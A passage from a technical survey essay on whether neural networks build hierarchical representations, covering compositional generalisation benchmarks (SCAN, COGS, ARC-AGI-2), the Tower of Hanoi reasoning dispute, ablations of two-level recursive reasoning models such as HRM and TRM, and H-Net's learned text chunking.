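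But a model's success when it writes out its steps is not evidence that stacking layers and training end to end has produced deep hierarchies inside the network. Scaling's defenders can claim that gradient training taught the model to write useful steps, but the studies of depth suggest that the network mostly doesn't hold every level of the hierarchy in its vectors.

The distinction matters most when no existing notation suits the data, as may be the case with the sensor readings from LeCun's jet engine. A model would have to invent a notation for the patterns in those readings or find the higher levels within its own layers, perhaps by running those layers more than once.

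## Whether trained networks generalise to new combinations

A network that builds larger units from smaller ones should handle familiar parts in arrangements that were not in its training data. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and they can test for it without deciding whether the levels are in the network's layers or in its written notes. Some tests put a known word into a new combination, as when a child who has just learned "skip" understands "skip twice". Others use problems that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Since 2017 networks have become much better at new combinations, but they still have difficulty with greater length and deeper nesting.

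### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The language has only 13 words, so a learner who works out what each one does can carry out every command. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. The results depended heavily on which commands they held back for the test:

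| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

A network trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, so the networks were not simply memorising commands. But nearly every shorter piece of the test commands had appeared in that 4%.

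"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because the action LTURN also occurred in many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the bare command "jump". The network's vector for "run" was close to the one for "look" (a cosine of 0.73), but the command closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. The network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of action as running. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

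One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that a person who understood the longer command would be very unlikely to make.

The "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" can take a modifier, and some English words, such as "hello", can't. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used a fairer test, in which "jump", "around" and "right" were all familiar from other combinations and only "jump around right" was new. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), recurrent networks generalised more on this test but still did not learn the rules, and convolutional networks did better on SCAN, though their errors were not systematic.

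### Practising on thousands of grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) got an ordinary transformer to pass the "jump" test by changing its training but not its architecture.

Their main experiment used 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the transformer saw a few instructions with their answers, then had to answer a new one. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the transformer couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn to work them out from each task's examples. This kind of training is called meta-learning.

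The researchers then gave the transformer and 25 people the same invented language. "Dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "lug" for a blue one. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. The harder instructions combine these words. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" swaps the whole phrase "wif blicket dax" with "lug", so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

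After 14 examples, people gave the right answer 80.7% of the time and the transformer 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5% and 77.8%. The transformer also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training answers at roughly the human rate.

With a simpler version of the method, which swaps word meanings during training, the error on SCAN's "jump" test fell from 99.27% to 0.22%.

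One objection is that the training supplied the structure. The program that generated the practice grammars gave each one four words for colours and three words that act on other words, and the test language had the same form. The transformer had therefore practised the skill that the test measured, on tasks designed by people who knew what that skill was. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. Their result is good evidence against the view that a network needs symbolic machinery to be systematic, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would make one systematic.

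*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* finds the same ability in large language models that learned from ordinary text, without the special practice. It suggests that predicting words may itself amount to meta-learning at a large enough scale. For instance, a manual defines a new term and then combines it with other words, so a model that picks up the definition will predict the rest better. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that such passages produce the ability.

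### What more data and larger networks achieve

Early evidence on scaling was discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks that turn questions into database queries, and found that new combinations stayed difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger language models, after further training on a similar task, generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Performance improved with model size when the examples were in the prompt instead, but smaller models with the further training still beat the larger ones.

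Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion in a fully controlled setting. They started with a collection of modules, each a table of weights. Each task combines a few modules in given proportions, and the sum becomes the first layer of a small network. The learner receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce that network's output. The learner is a plain multilayer perceptron with no built-in means of separating the modules.

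When the researchers increased the number of training tasks and the size of the learner, the learner became almost perfect on combinations it had never seen. With 16 modules and up to three per task, its predictions explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, depending on how the researchers described the task. The learner also generalised when the description consisted only of example inputs and outputs. In learners that generalised well, a linear probe could identify which modules a task used.

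Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the number of neurons needed for a general solution grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 multiplies the number of possible three-module combinations by almost nine, from 560 to 4,960, but only about doubles the neurons needed. A learner that memorised each combination would soon exceed its capacity. Gradient descent found the compact solution in the experiments, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

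The result depends on what the training tasks cover. Every module has to appear often enough, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the training data cannot determine how modules 3 and 12 combine, because different rules would fit equally well.

SCAN's "jump" test doesn't meet this last condition, because "jump" appears in training only on its own. The training data therefore don't determine what "jump twice" means, and no amount of scaling could change that. A learner can get it right only by assuming that "jump" behaves like "walk" and "run". People seem to start with that assumption, while Lake and Baroni's transformer learned it through practice.

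Two more papers suggest that results depend on the data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that, for images, the diversity of the training data matters more than its quantity. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) shows that, whatever the architecture, scores can vary widely just because of how researchers divide the combinations between training and test sets. A low score on one division is therefore weak evidence against an architecture.

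This supports scaling, but only for a limited kind of composition. Adding modules together ignores their order and never puts one inside another. A system that could only add would give "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" the same representation, which is the problem Smolensky's role vectors were meant to solve. No one knows what the modules of real text are, so no one can check whether a training set covers them. Redhardt and colleagues found that the amount of data needed still depends on the architecture, with transformers needing less than plain networks.

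### Nesting deeper than in training

COGS, a test from 2020, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Eighteen of its 21 kinds of test item use familiar words in new ways, and the other three use new sentence structures. Some of those three nest phrases more deeply than the training data does. For example, a network trained on phrases like "a coin in a cup on a table" might have to translate "a coin in a cup on a table in a room on a boat".

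Lake and Baroni's 2023 method had an error rate of 0.87% on new uses of words, but it got every example wrong on the three new structures and on SCAN's longer commands. Its training swapped the meanings of words, which gave it practice with new words but not with new structures. It did much better on longer answers in the invented language, where the training grammars also varied in structure.

Part of the difficulty comes from the notation in COGS, where each variable in a formula is numbered by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. In the formula for "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the balloon is x₁ and the drawing is x₃. A sentence longer than any in training therefore needs labels that the network has never had to produce. Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts argued in 2023 that incidental details like this account for some of the failures on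 COGS.

They probably don't account for all of them. On SLOG, a successor from the same year with 17 kinds of new structure, transformers reached 40.6%, while a parser with built-in grammatical structure reached 70.8%. The built-in structure helped a good deal but didn't solve the problem, though these transformers were far smaller than today's leading models.

How far a network can go beyond its training also depends on the task. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text it has processed, to use an external memory. On chains of logical calculations, it could handle graphs of 1,000 nodes after training on smaller ones. It managed a much smaller increase in size on the Tower of Hanoi, which is harder to extend because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

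### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution for n disks contains the solution for n − 1 twice:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the second peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
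3. Move the n − 1 disks from the second peg to the third.

The number of moves for n disks is T(n) = 2 · T(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but that its accuracy fell to almost nothing at around eight. The other models showed the same pattern. Close to the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

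Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests measured how much text a model could write more than how well it could reason. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is over the models' limit of 64,000. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, as Lawsen recognised. He suggested that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Apple's revised paper reports that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and cutting an answer short doesn't explain an illegal move at that point.

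A better explanation for part of the collapse is that small errors add up. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but gets each move right with a fixed probability:

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time would seem to lose the ability to reason somewhere between five and ten disks, even though its understanding had not changed. One wrong move can ruin the whole solution, just as one phone call makes Tempus, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable, lose all his work on an unfinished watch.

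A fixed error rate doesn't explain all the results, however. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve, whereas a fixed rate would put the first error at about the same place in both. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, to rule out unlucky random choices, and it did slightly worse.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer does not fully explain the failure. Errors could still accumulate across requests, however, because one bad batch of moves ruins the attempt.

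Lawsen was clearly right about another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With three places in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted those cases as failures. Apple's revised paper drops them but notes that models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with four places in the boat, but struggled most with four or five pairs and three places.

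In the 100-pair version, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings that repeat the same two steps. But in the Tower of Hanoi, moving a tower involves moving the smaller towers within it, so the player must keep track of nested tasks. A model can therefore manage hundreds of steps in a simple loop and still fail on a shorter problem with more structure.

When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote one that correctly solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, though he ran only a few trials. The program captures the puzzle's hierarchy because it is a function that calls itself on a smaller tower. But it is a standard textbook exercise, and Apple's researchers object that models have probably seen it many times. That objection does not apply to GPT-6 Astra's programs for unfamiliar games.

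Tests of newer models have not settled the dispute. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Kimi K2 and others on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. It again reports that performance collapses sharply once a solution becomes too long for the model to keep track of the position. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the limit may have moved since. *LEAD* (2026) is more informative because it gives the model the best strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks. Losing track is a bookkeeping error, and few people would write out 1,023 moves without one. A wrong choice of move would be stronger evidence that the model has not grasped the recursion.

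### The rise on ARC-AGI-2

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of Chollet's benchmark, have no well-known solution. Each puzzle gives examples as pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule that links them to a new grid and get every cell right. The rule often has several interacting parts. In a made-up example, shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two holes turn blue, except that any shape inside a frame keeps its colour. This rule combines the familiar concepts of holes, colours and frames in a new way.

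Scores have risen from almost nothing to nearly full marks in about 16 months:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Winner of the annual competition | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement system | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table, while ARC Prize verified the score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The competition winner was tested on a separate private set of puzzles, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. ARC Prize reported that the winner cost $0.20 per puzzle, against $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

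Anyone who said in 2025 that language models could not combine rules in new ways has to explain these scores. But the scores don't show how the models solve the puzzles, because the benchmark checks only the final grid. Over the same period, developers also changed the models' size, their training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the reasoning they write. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the year's defining theme. This loop repeatedly revises a candidate program for one puzzle, much like the program search Chollet favours.

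A high score could therefore mean that the network has learned reusable parts and combines them in its layers. It could also mean that the system writes out many combinations and keeps the one that fits, or that its training covered so many similar puzzles that few combinations were new. The software around a model can also affect scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports this gain without a change of model.

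Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model the same puzzles with and without written reasoning, and by increasing the number of rules per puzzle until it fails. They would also need to know which combinations were in the model's training data. Redhardt and colleagues could count them because they generated every task themselves, but the companies whose models score highest do not publish their training data.

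## Whether two-level reasoning models owe their results to the hierarchy

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver with two networks that work at different speeds. They credited its scores to this design. Because HRM's code and training data are public, outsiders can test how each part contributes, which they can't do with the much larger systems that lead on ARC-AGI-2. Other researchers have since replaced the two levels, merged them and added a third, making HRM one of the few built-in hierarchies that anyone has tested piece by piece.

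### A slow network and a fast one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the brain, where higher regions work on longer timescales than the sensory and motor regions they guide. HRM takes in a whole puzzle at once, such as the 81 cells of a Sudoku, and fills in all the cells of the answer together, without writing out any steps. Each of its networks is a four-layer transformer with its own state, which consists of 512 numbers for every cell. If x is the encoded puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow one, the updates are

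z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The fast network updates its state twice, then the slow network updates once. Each segment runs this cycle twice, for a total of six updates and 24 layers of computation. With up to 16 segments per puzzle, the computation can be 384 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers.

Networks that update a single state over and over tend to settle too soon, and the two speeds are meant to prevent this. Suppose the state is a number that moves halfway towards 16 at each step. From 0 it goes to 8, 12, 14 and 15, with each step half the size of the last. If a slower network now changes the target to 0, the next step is 7.5, and the fast network is making useful updates again. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence. In their account, the slow network plans and the fast one carries out the detailed search.

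Ordinary backpropagation through such a long chain would have to store every intermediate state. HRM instead sends the gradient through only the last update of each network and treats everything earlier as fixed. This shortcut assumes that the states have settled. For example, if a state settles where z = J·z + w, then z = w/(1 − J), and the exact gradient of z with respect to w is

1/(1 − J) = 1 + J + J² + …

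The shortcut keeps only the first term. With J = 0.5, the exact gradient is 2 and the shortcut gives 1, which has the right sign but half the size. This justification fails if the state hasn't settled, and two fast updates per cycle leave it little time to settle.

This whole process runs inside an outer loop. After each segment, the model produces a complete answer, and training compares it with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the states the previous one ended with, so the model learns to improve a draft. A small extra output is trained to signal when to stop. Any network could run inside such a loop, with or without levels, which turned out to be important for explaining the results.

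### What Wang and colleagues claimed

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks. Wang and colleagues compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. They also reported that HRM was nearly perfect on hard Sudokus and on finding the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes, where language models that wrote out their reasoning solved nothing.

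The near-perfect Sudoku result seems to come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles, not 1,000. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that the Sudoku model Sapient released solved 93 of 200 puzzles.

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size as HRM, and HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1. But the transformer lacked both HRM's two levels and its learned stopping rule, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

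Their other evidence concerned the resemblance to brains. They measured how many independent directions each state varied in, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while a single variance with the rest at zero gives 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow state had a PR of about 90 and the fast state about 30. In an untrained copy both were close to 41. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also vary in more directions than sensory areas do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational: training made the two states different, but the difference may not be what solves the puzzles.

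### Swapping in an ordinary transformer

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published two months later, first checked HRM's scores on hidden tasks, which were 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

The analysis then changed parts of the system one at a time, including its use of altered copies of each puzzle. HRM trains on up to 1,000 rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of each puzzle. It also solves altered versions of the test puzzle and submits the two most common answers.

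| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer with as many parameters replaces the two networks | Score falls by about 5 points |
| Training allows one round of refinement instead of none | Score rises by 13 points |
| Training allows eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training uses only the evaluation tasks' own examples | 31% instead of 41% |
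| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The outer loop therefore made a much bigger difference than the hierarchy. ARC Prize matched the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. HRM used more, which favours it, so the five-point difference may overstate what the hierarchy contributes. ARC Prize also did not try to tune the transformer's settings.

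With only one pass through the outer loop, the two models did equally well. This weakens the claim about hierarchy, because a single pass already contains two full cycles of fast and slow updates. HRM pulled ahead with more passes, then lost part of its lead as the number grew. Its score fell when ARC Prize either raised or lowered the number of fast and slow updates, which favours the original design. But this might only mean that Wang and colleagues had tuned the other settings to suit two of each.

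The refinement loop mattered mostly during training. ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 passes and allowed it only one at test time. It still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points, and further passes at test time added less. So on these puzzles, training a model to refine its answer seems to improve even its first answer.

### What the two states hold

Rodrigues and Kang ran a similar comparison on Sudoku, which usually takes many dependent steps to solve. An eight-layer transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM. A variant that shared its weights solved 48.4%. A transformer that made one pass never solved more than 0.4%.

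The repeated transformer had no levels and, by its description, applied 128 layers where HRM applied 384. Its small lead over HRM means little, because Rodrigues and Kang chose its best checkpoint using the same 500 puzzles, and its score dropped to 32.6% after one more epoch of training. Checkpoint selection can't explain the far larger gap between about 50% and 0.4%, so the models need repetition, but not levels, to do well on Sudoku.

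They also altered HRM's states while it ran. On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero at the last step cost 26 points of accuracy per cell, while doing this to the fast state at any one tested step cost less than a point. The slow state apparently held the draft solution, and the fast state served as scratch paper. (The model did need its scratch paper, since removing the fast state at every step cost 19 points.)

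In mazes, by contrast, when the researchers replaced the fast state with one from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth segment onwards. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step. The unfinished route was mainly in the fast state, although the slow state still mattered for the final answer. "Planner" and "worker" are poor names for the two networks, because training divided the work differently for each kind of puzzle.

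Neither arrangement is a hierarchy in the sense of larger units built from smaller ones. A draft Sudoku solution and the scratch work for it describe the same 81 cells. These experiments found no sign that the slow state represented a subgoal, such as "finish the top row first", while the fast state worked out the digits.

The slow state also didn't always settle, though the gradient shortcut assumes it does. On solved Sudokus its updates shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09, but on unsolved ones it kept changing. Rodrigues and Kang cite *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), which found similar violations of this assumption and argues that HRM is a structured guesser.

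### Successors with fewer parts

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, TRM keeps a current answer y and a set of working values z. It updates z several times, uses the result to revise y, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM still has a fast state (z) and a slow one (y), but the slow state is just the current answer, and the same network updates both.

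Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a version with several working states instead of one. It solved 77.6% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary TRM. This is weak evidence against extra levels, because the version added states without arranging them in levels. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that each of those states changed once per round. No slower state gathered the results of a faster one.

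The Universal Reasoning Model (URM), from December 2025, goes further and repeatedly updates a single state. It also adds a short convolution. Neri and colleagues give these published figures:

| Model | Networks | States | Parameters in the network | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 27.3 million | 40.3% in two attempts |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 6.8 million | 44.6% in two attempts |
| URM | 1 | 1 | 13.7 million | 53.8% in one attempt |

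Scores rose as the levels were removed, but the training method also changed with each model. TRM, for instance, backpropagates through its entire last cycle and averages its weights during training. The table shows that a model can do well on these puzzles without HRM's levels, but not whether the levels lowered the scores.

### Changing one thing at a time

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, tried to separate these factors by training the whole family with the same code and data. They also built a model of their own, with one shared network of 13.6 million parameters that updates a fast and a slow state. Some of their results, in percent:

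| Task | One-pass transformer | HRM | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 18.3 | 50.0 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1, one attempt | 30.75 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5 | 40.3 | 59.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 1.67 | 4.17 | 11.67 |

Repetition greatly improved results on Sudokus and mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, the one-pass transformer was competitive with HRM, although it does far less computation per answer. The best ARC-AGI-2 score among these models, 11.67%, is far below the scores above 90% that leading language models reach.

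Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they retrained HRM and TRM, but several of their figures, including 40.3% for HRM and 44.6% for TRM, match the published ones to the decimal. Retraining would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so the comparison may be less uniform than it appears.

A more direct test compared separate fast and slow networks with a shared one, keeping the total number of parameters equal. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and simulating patterns of cells, and they were nearly identical on arithmetic. Splitting the network in two therefore has no consistent benefit. Both versions still updated one state more often than the other, so the test doesn't show whether using two speeds helps.

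The gradient path mattered far more. In the arithmetic task, the model has to restore the missing operators in an expression, given the result. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained the same model eight times, changing only which of its updates the gradient passed through, and tested it on expressions whose results were larger than any in training. Final accuracy was 13.9% when the gradient passed through only the last fast and last slow update, as in HRM, and 71.2% when it passed through the last two cycles. Each setting had only one run, but the 57-point gap is more than ten times the one ARC Prize found when it removed the levels. Researchers who change the architecture and the gradient path together could easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

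### Adding a third level

Even if two levels help little, a deeper hierarchy might help more. Neri and colleagues tested this by adding an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and URM. The intermediate state updates once after every two updates of the fast state. The slow state updates after four of these cycles in HRM and after two in TRM, while URM has no slow state. The intermediate state reuses an existing network, so it adds no parameters.

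The extra state gave no consistent gain in accuracy. TRM predicted 59.9% of the symbols in the answer grids correctly without it and 58.6% with it, and URM reached 62.8% with or without it after its longer training run. HRM's accuracy was almost the same in one pair of runs, at 60.6% and 60.3%, but in another pair it fell from 58.1% to 42.4% with the extra state.

We can't tell from these figures whether the hierarchy helps, because none of the models had learned to solve the puzzles. Getting 60% of the symbols right is far from getting a whole grid right, and neither version of TRM produced a correct grid for any of the 419 test inputs in two attempts. Neri and colleagues had a single-GPU budget and used batches of 32 examples, whereas the published TRM recipe used batches of 768 and about three days on four H100 chips. The benefit of a hierarchy might appear only once the model can solve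 some puzzles, so they leave the question open and call for longer training, several random starts and a flat HRM with as many fast updates as the nested one. In their tests the nested HRM made six times as many fast updates as the flat one, so even if it had clearly done better, the extra updates could have been the reason.

### What small puzzle solvers can show about general systems

HRM's ARC-AGI score measures a different ability from a language model's. A language model is given a new puzzle's examples in its prompt and has to work out the rule with its weights fixed. HRM's training data included the worked examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, along with 400 training tasks and 160 from a related collection. The test answers were not included, so ARC Prize does not regard this as a leak. When HRM answers, it receives the test grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but no examples.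 It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier wasn't in its training data.

The identifiers also add many parameters to HRM. Neri and colleagues count 449 million in the identifier table, which stores a vector of 512 numbers for each of about 876,000 puzzle versions. The usual figure of 27 million parameters excludes this table.

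ARC Prize interprets the training as a program search in which gradient descent encodes each task's rule in the weights. It later noted that such networks are small for the scores they reach, which is an achievement. The approach also resembles what Chollet wants from program search, but the network needs new training for a new puzzle, while a person can start after seeing three examples.

No single two-level reasoning model has learned several kinds of puzzle well at once. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one model with 27 million parameters on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and cell patterns together. It solved 28% of the arithmetic problems, fewer than 0.1% of the cell patterns, and no Sudokus or mazes. They stopped after 300 of a planned 2,000 epochs and did only one run, so better training might succeed. Still, the strong results from two-level models come from training a separate model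 for each kind of task.

The evidence against HRM's hierarchy is therefore good, but it comes only from tasks on grids. A Sudoku always has 81 cells, and the model can hold a complete draft of the solution throughout. A journey to Paris has no fixed grid, and the traveller gains a lot from treating the drive to the airport as one step. HRM's slow state is as large and detailed as its fast one, so its failure to benefit much from two speeds doesn't count against LeCun's stack of predictors, which is supposed to discard detail at each level, or against Hinton's islands.

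Researchers have begun to use the two-speed design for language, where the hierarchy might contribute more. *Mimir* (2026) describes a looped language model with 1.38 billion parameters, not counting its word vectors, that has one stack of layers for fast processing and another for slow. As with HRM in 2025, a high score for such a model would not show whether the hierarchy was responsible unless someone also trained a single-stack version on the same text, with the same number of layer applications and the same gradient path.

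## Whether built-in levels improve scaling or save data

Even a well-matched test of Mimir would cover only one model size, and an architecture that performs better at one size can perform worse at another. Researchers can train each design at several sizes and compare the curves to measure how much computation or data built-in levels save, and whether the saving grows with scale.

### A fixed saving and a growing one

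Loss falls roughly as a power of the training computation C:

loss = a · C^(−b)

An architecture can improve on this by lowering the constant a or by raising the exponent b. Suppose an ordinary transformer has a = 3 and b = 0.05, with C counted in multiples of some small budget. One rival lowers a to 2.9. To match it, the transformer needs (3/2.9)^(1/0.05) times the computation, or about twice as much, whatever the budget. Another rival keeps a at 3 but raises b to 0.055. To match this one at budget C, the transformer needs C^1.1, which is C^0.1 times as much:

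| Rival's budget | Extra computation to match the lower constant | Extra computation to match the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.0 times | 7.9 times |

A researcher who tested both designs at a budget of 100 would prefer the wrong one for large models. Fits to real data also include a minimum loss, as the Chinchilla formula does. A small error in that minimum changes the estimate of b, so exponents are hard to measure.

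On artificial grammars, a network whose blocks matched the grammar had the better scaling exponent. The full hierarchy of real text is unknown, so the nearest equivalent is a network that learns where its blocks should begin and end.

### How H-Net learns to cut text into chunks

Ordinary language models already have one built-in level. Before training starts, a tokeniser cuts the text into words and fragments by fixed rules, and the network can't change them. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, replaced the tokeniser with a level that the network learns by gradient descent along with everything else. Their design, H-Net, works as follows:

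1. A small encoder reads the text one byte at a time (in English, one letter or space) and produces a vector for each byte.
2. A routing module compares each byte's vector with the previous one. The boundary score is p = ½(1 − cosine), where the cosine measures how similar the two are after a learned transformation. A cosine of 0.8 gives p = 0.1, so the byte stays in the current chunk. A cosine of −0.6 gives p = 0.8, and any score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk.
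3. Only the vectors at the boundaries go on to the main network, which holds most of the parameters. If chunks average five bytes, this network runs once for every five bytes of text.
4. The model repeats the main network's output for each chunk until the next boundary and adds back the encoder's byte-by-byte detail. A small decoder then predicts the next byte.

The difficulty is training the second step, because no gradient passes through a yes-or-no boundary. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the one before:

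blended output = p · (this chunk) + (1 − p) · (previous blended output)

If this chunk's output is 10, the previous one is 4 and p is 0.6, the result is 7.6. Raising p to 0.61 gives 7.66. Small changes in p now change the error, so gradient descent can learn whether the boundary was useful. When the model predicts a boundary with high confidence, p is close to 1 and there is almost no blending.

Without an extra penalty, the model might start a chunk at every byte or hardly ever start one. The penalty pushes it towards a target rate. If the target is one chunk per six bytes, the penalty is 1 at that rate and 6 if every byte starts a chunk. The model can still depart from the target, and the one-level version settled at chunks of just under five bytes.

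The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger chunks. The encoder and decoder use Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the input so far, because transformer layers performed much worse there.

### What one and two levels gained

Hwang and colleagues gave every model the same text and nearly the same computation per byte. They did not match the number of parameters. The loss here is in bits per byte, and accuracy is the average over seven standard tests:

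| Model | Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget: tokenised transformer | 760 million | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Chunks cut at spaces | 850 million | 0.755 | 53.4% |
| One learned level | 680 million | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| Two learned levels | 870 million | 0.743 | 55.5% |
| Larger budget: tokenised transformer | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| Chunks cut at spaces | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1% |
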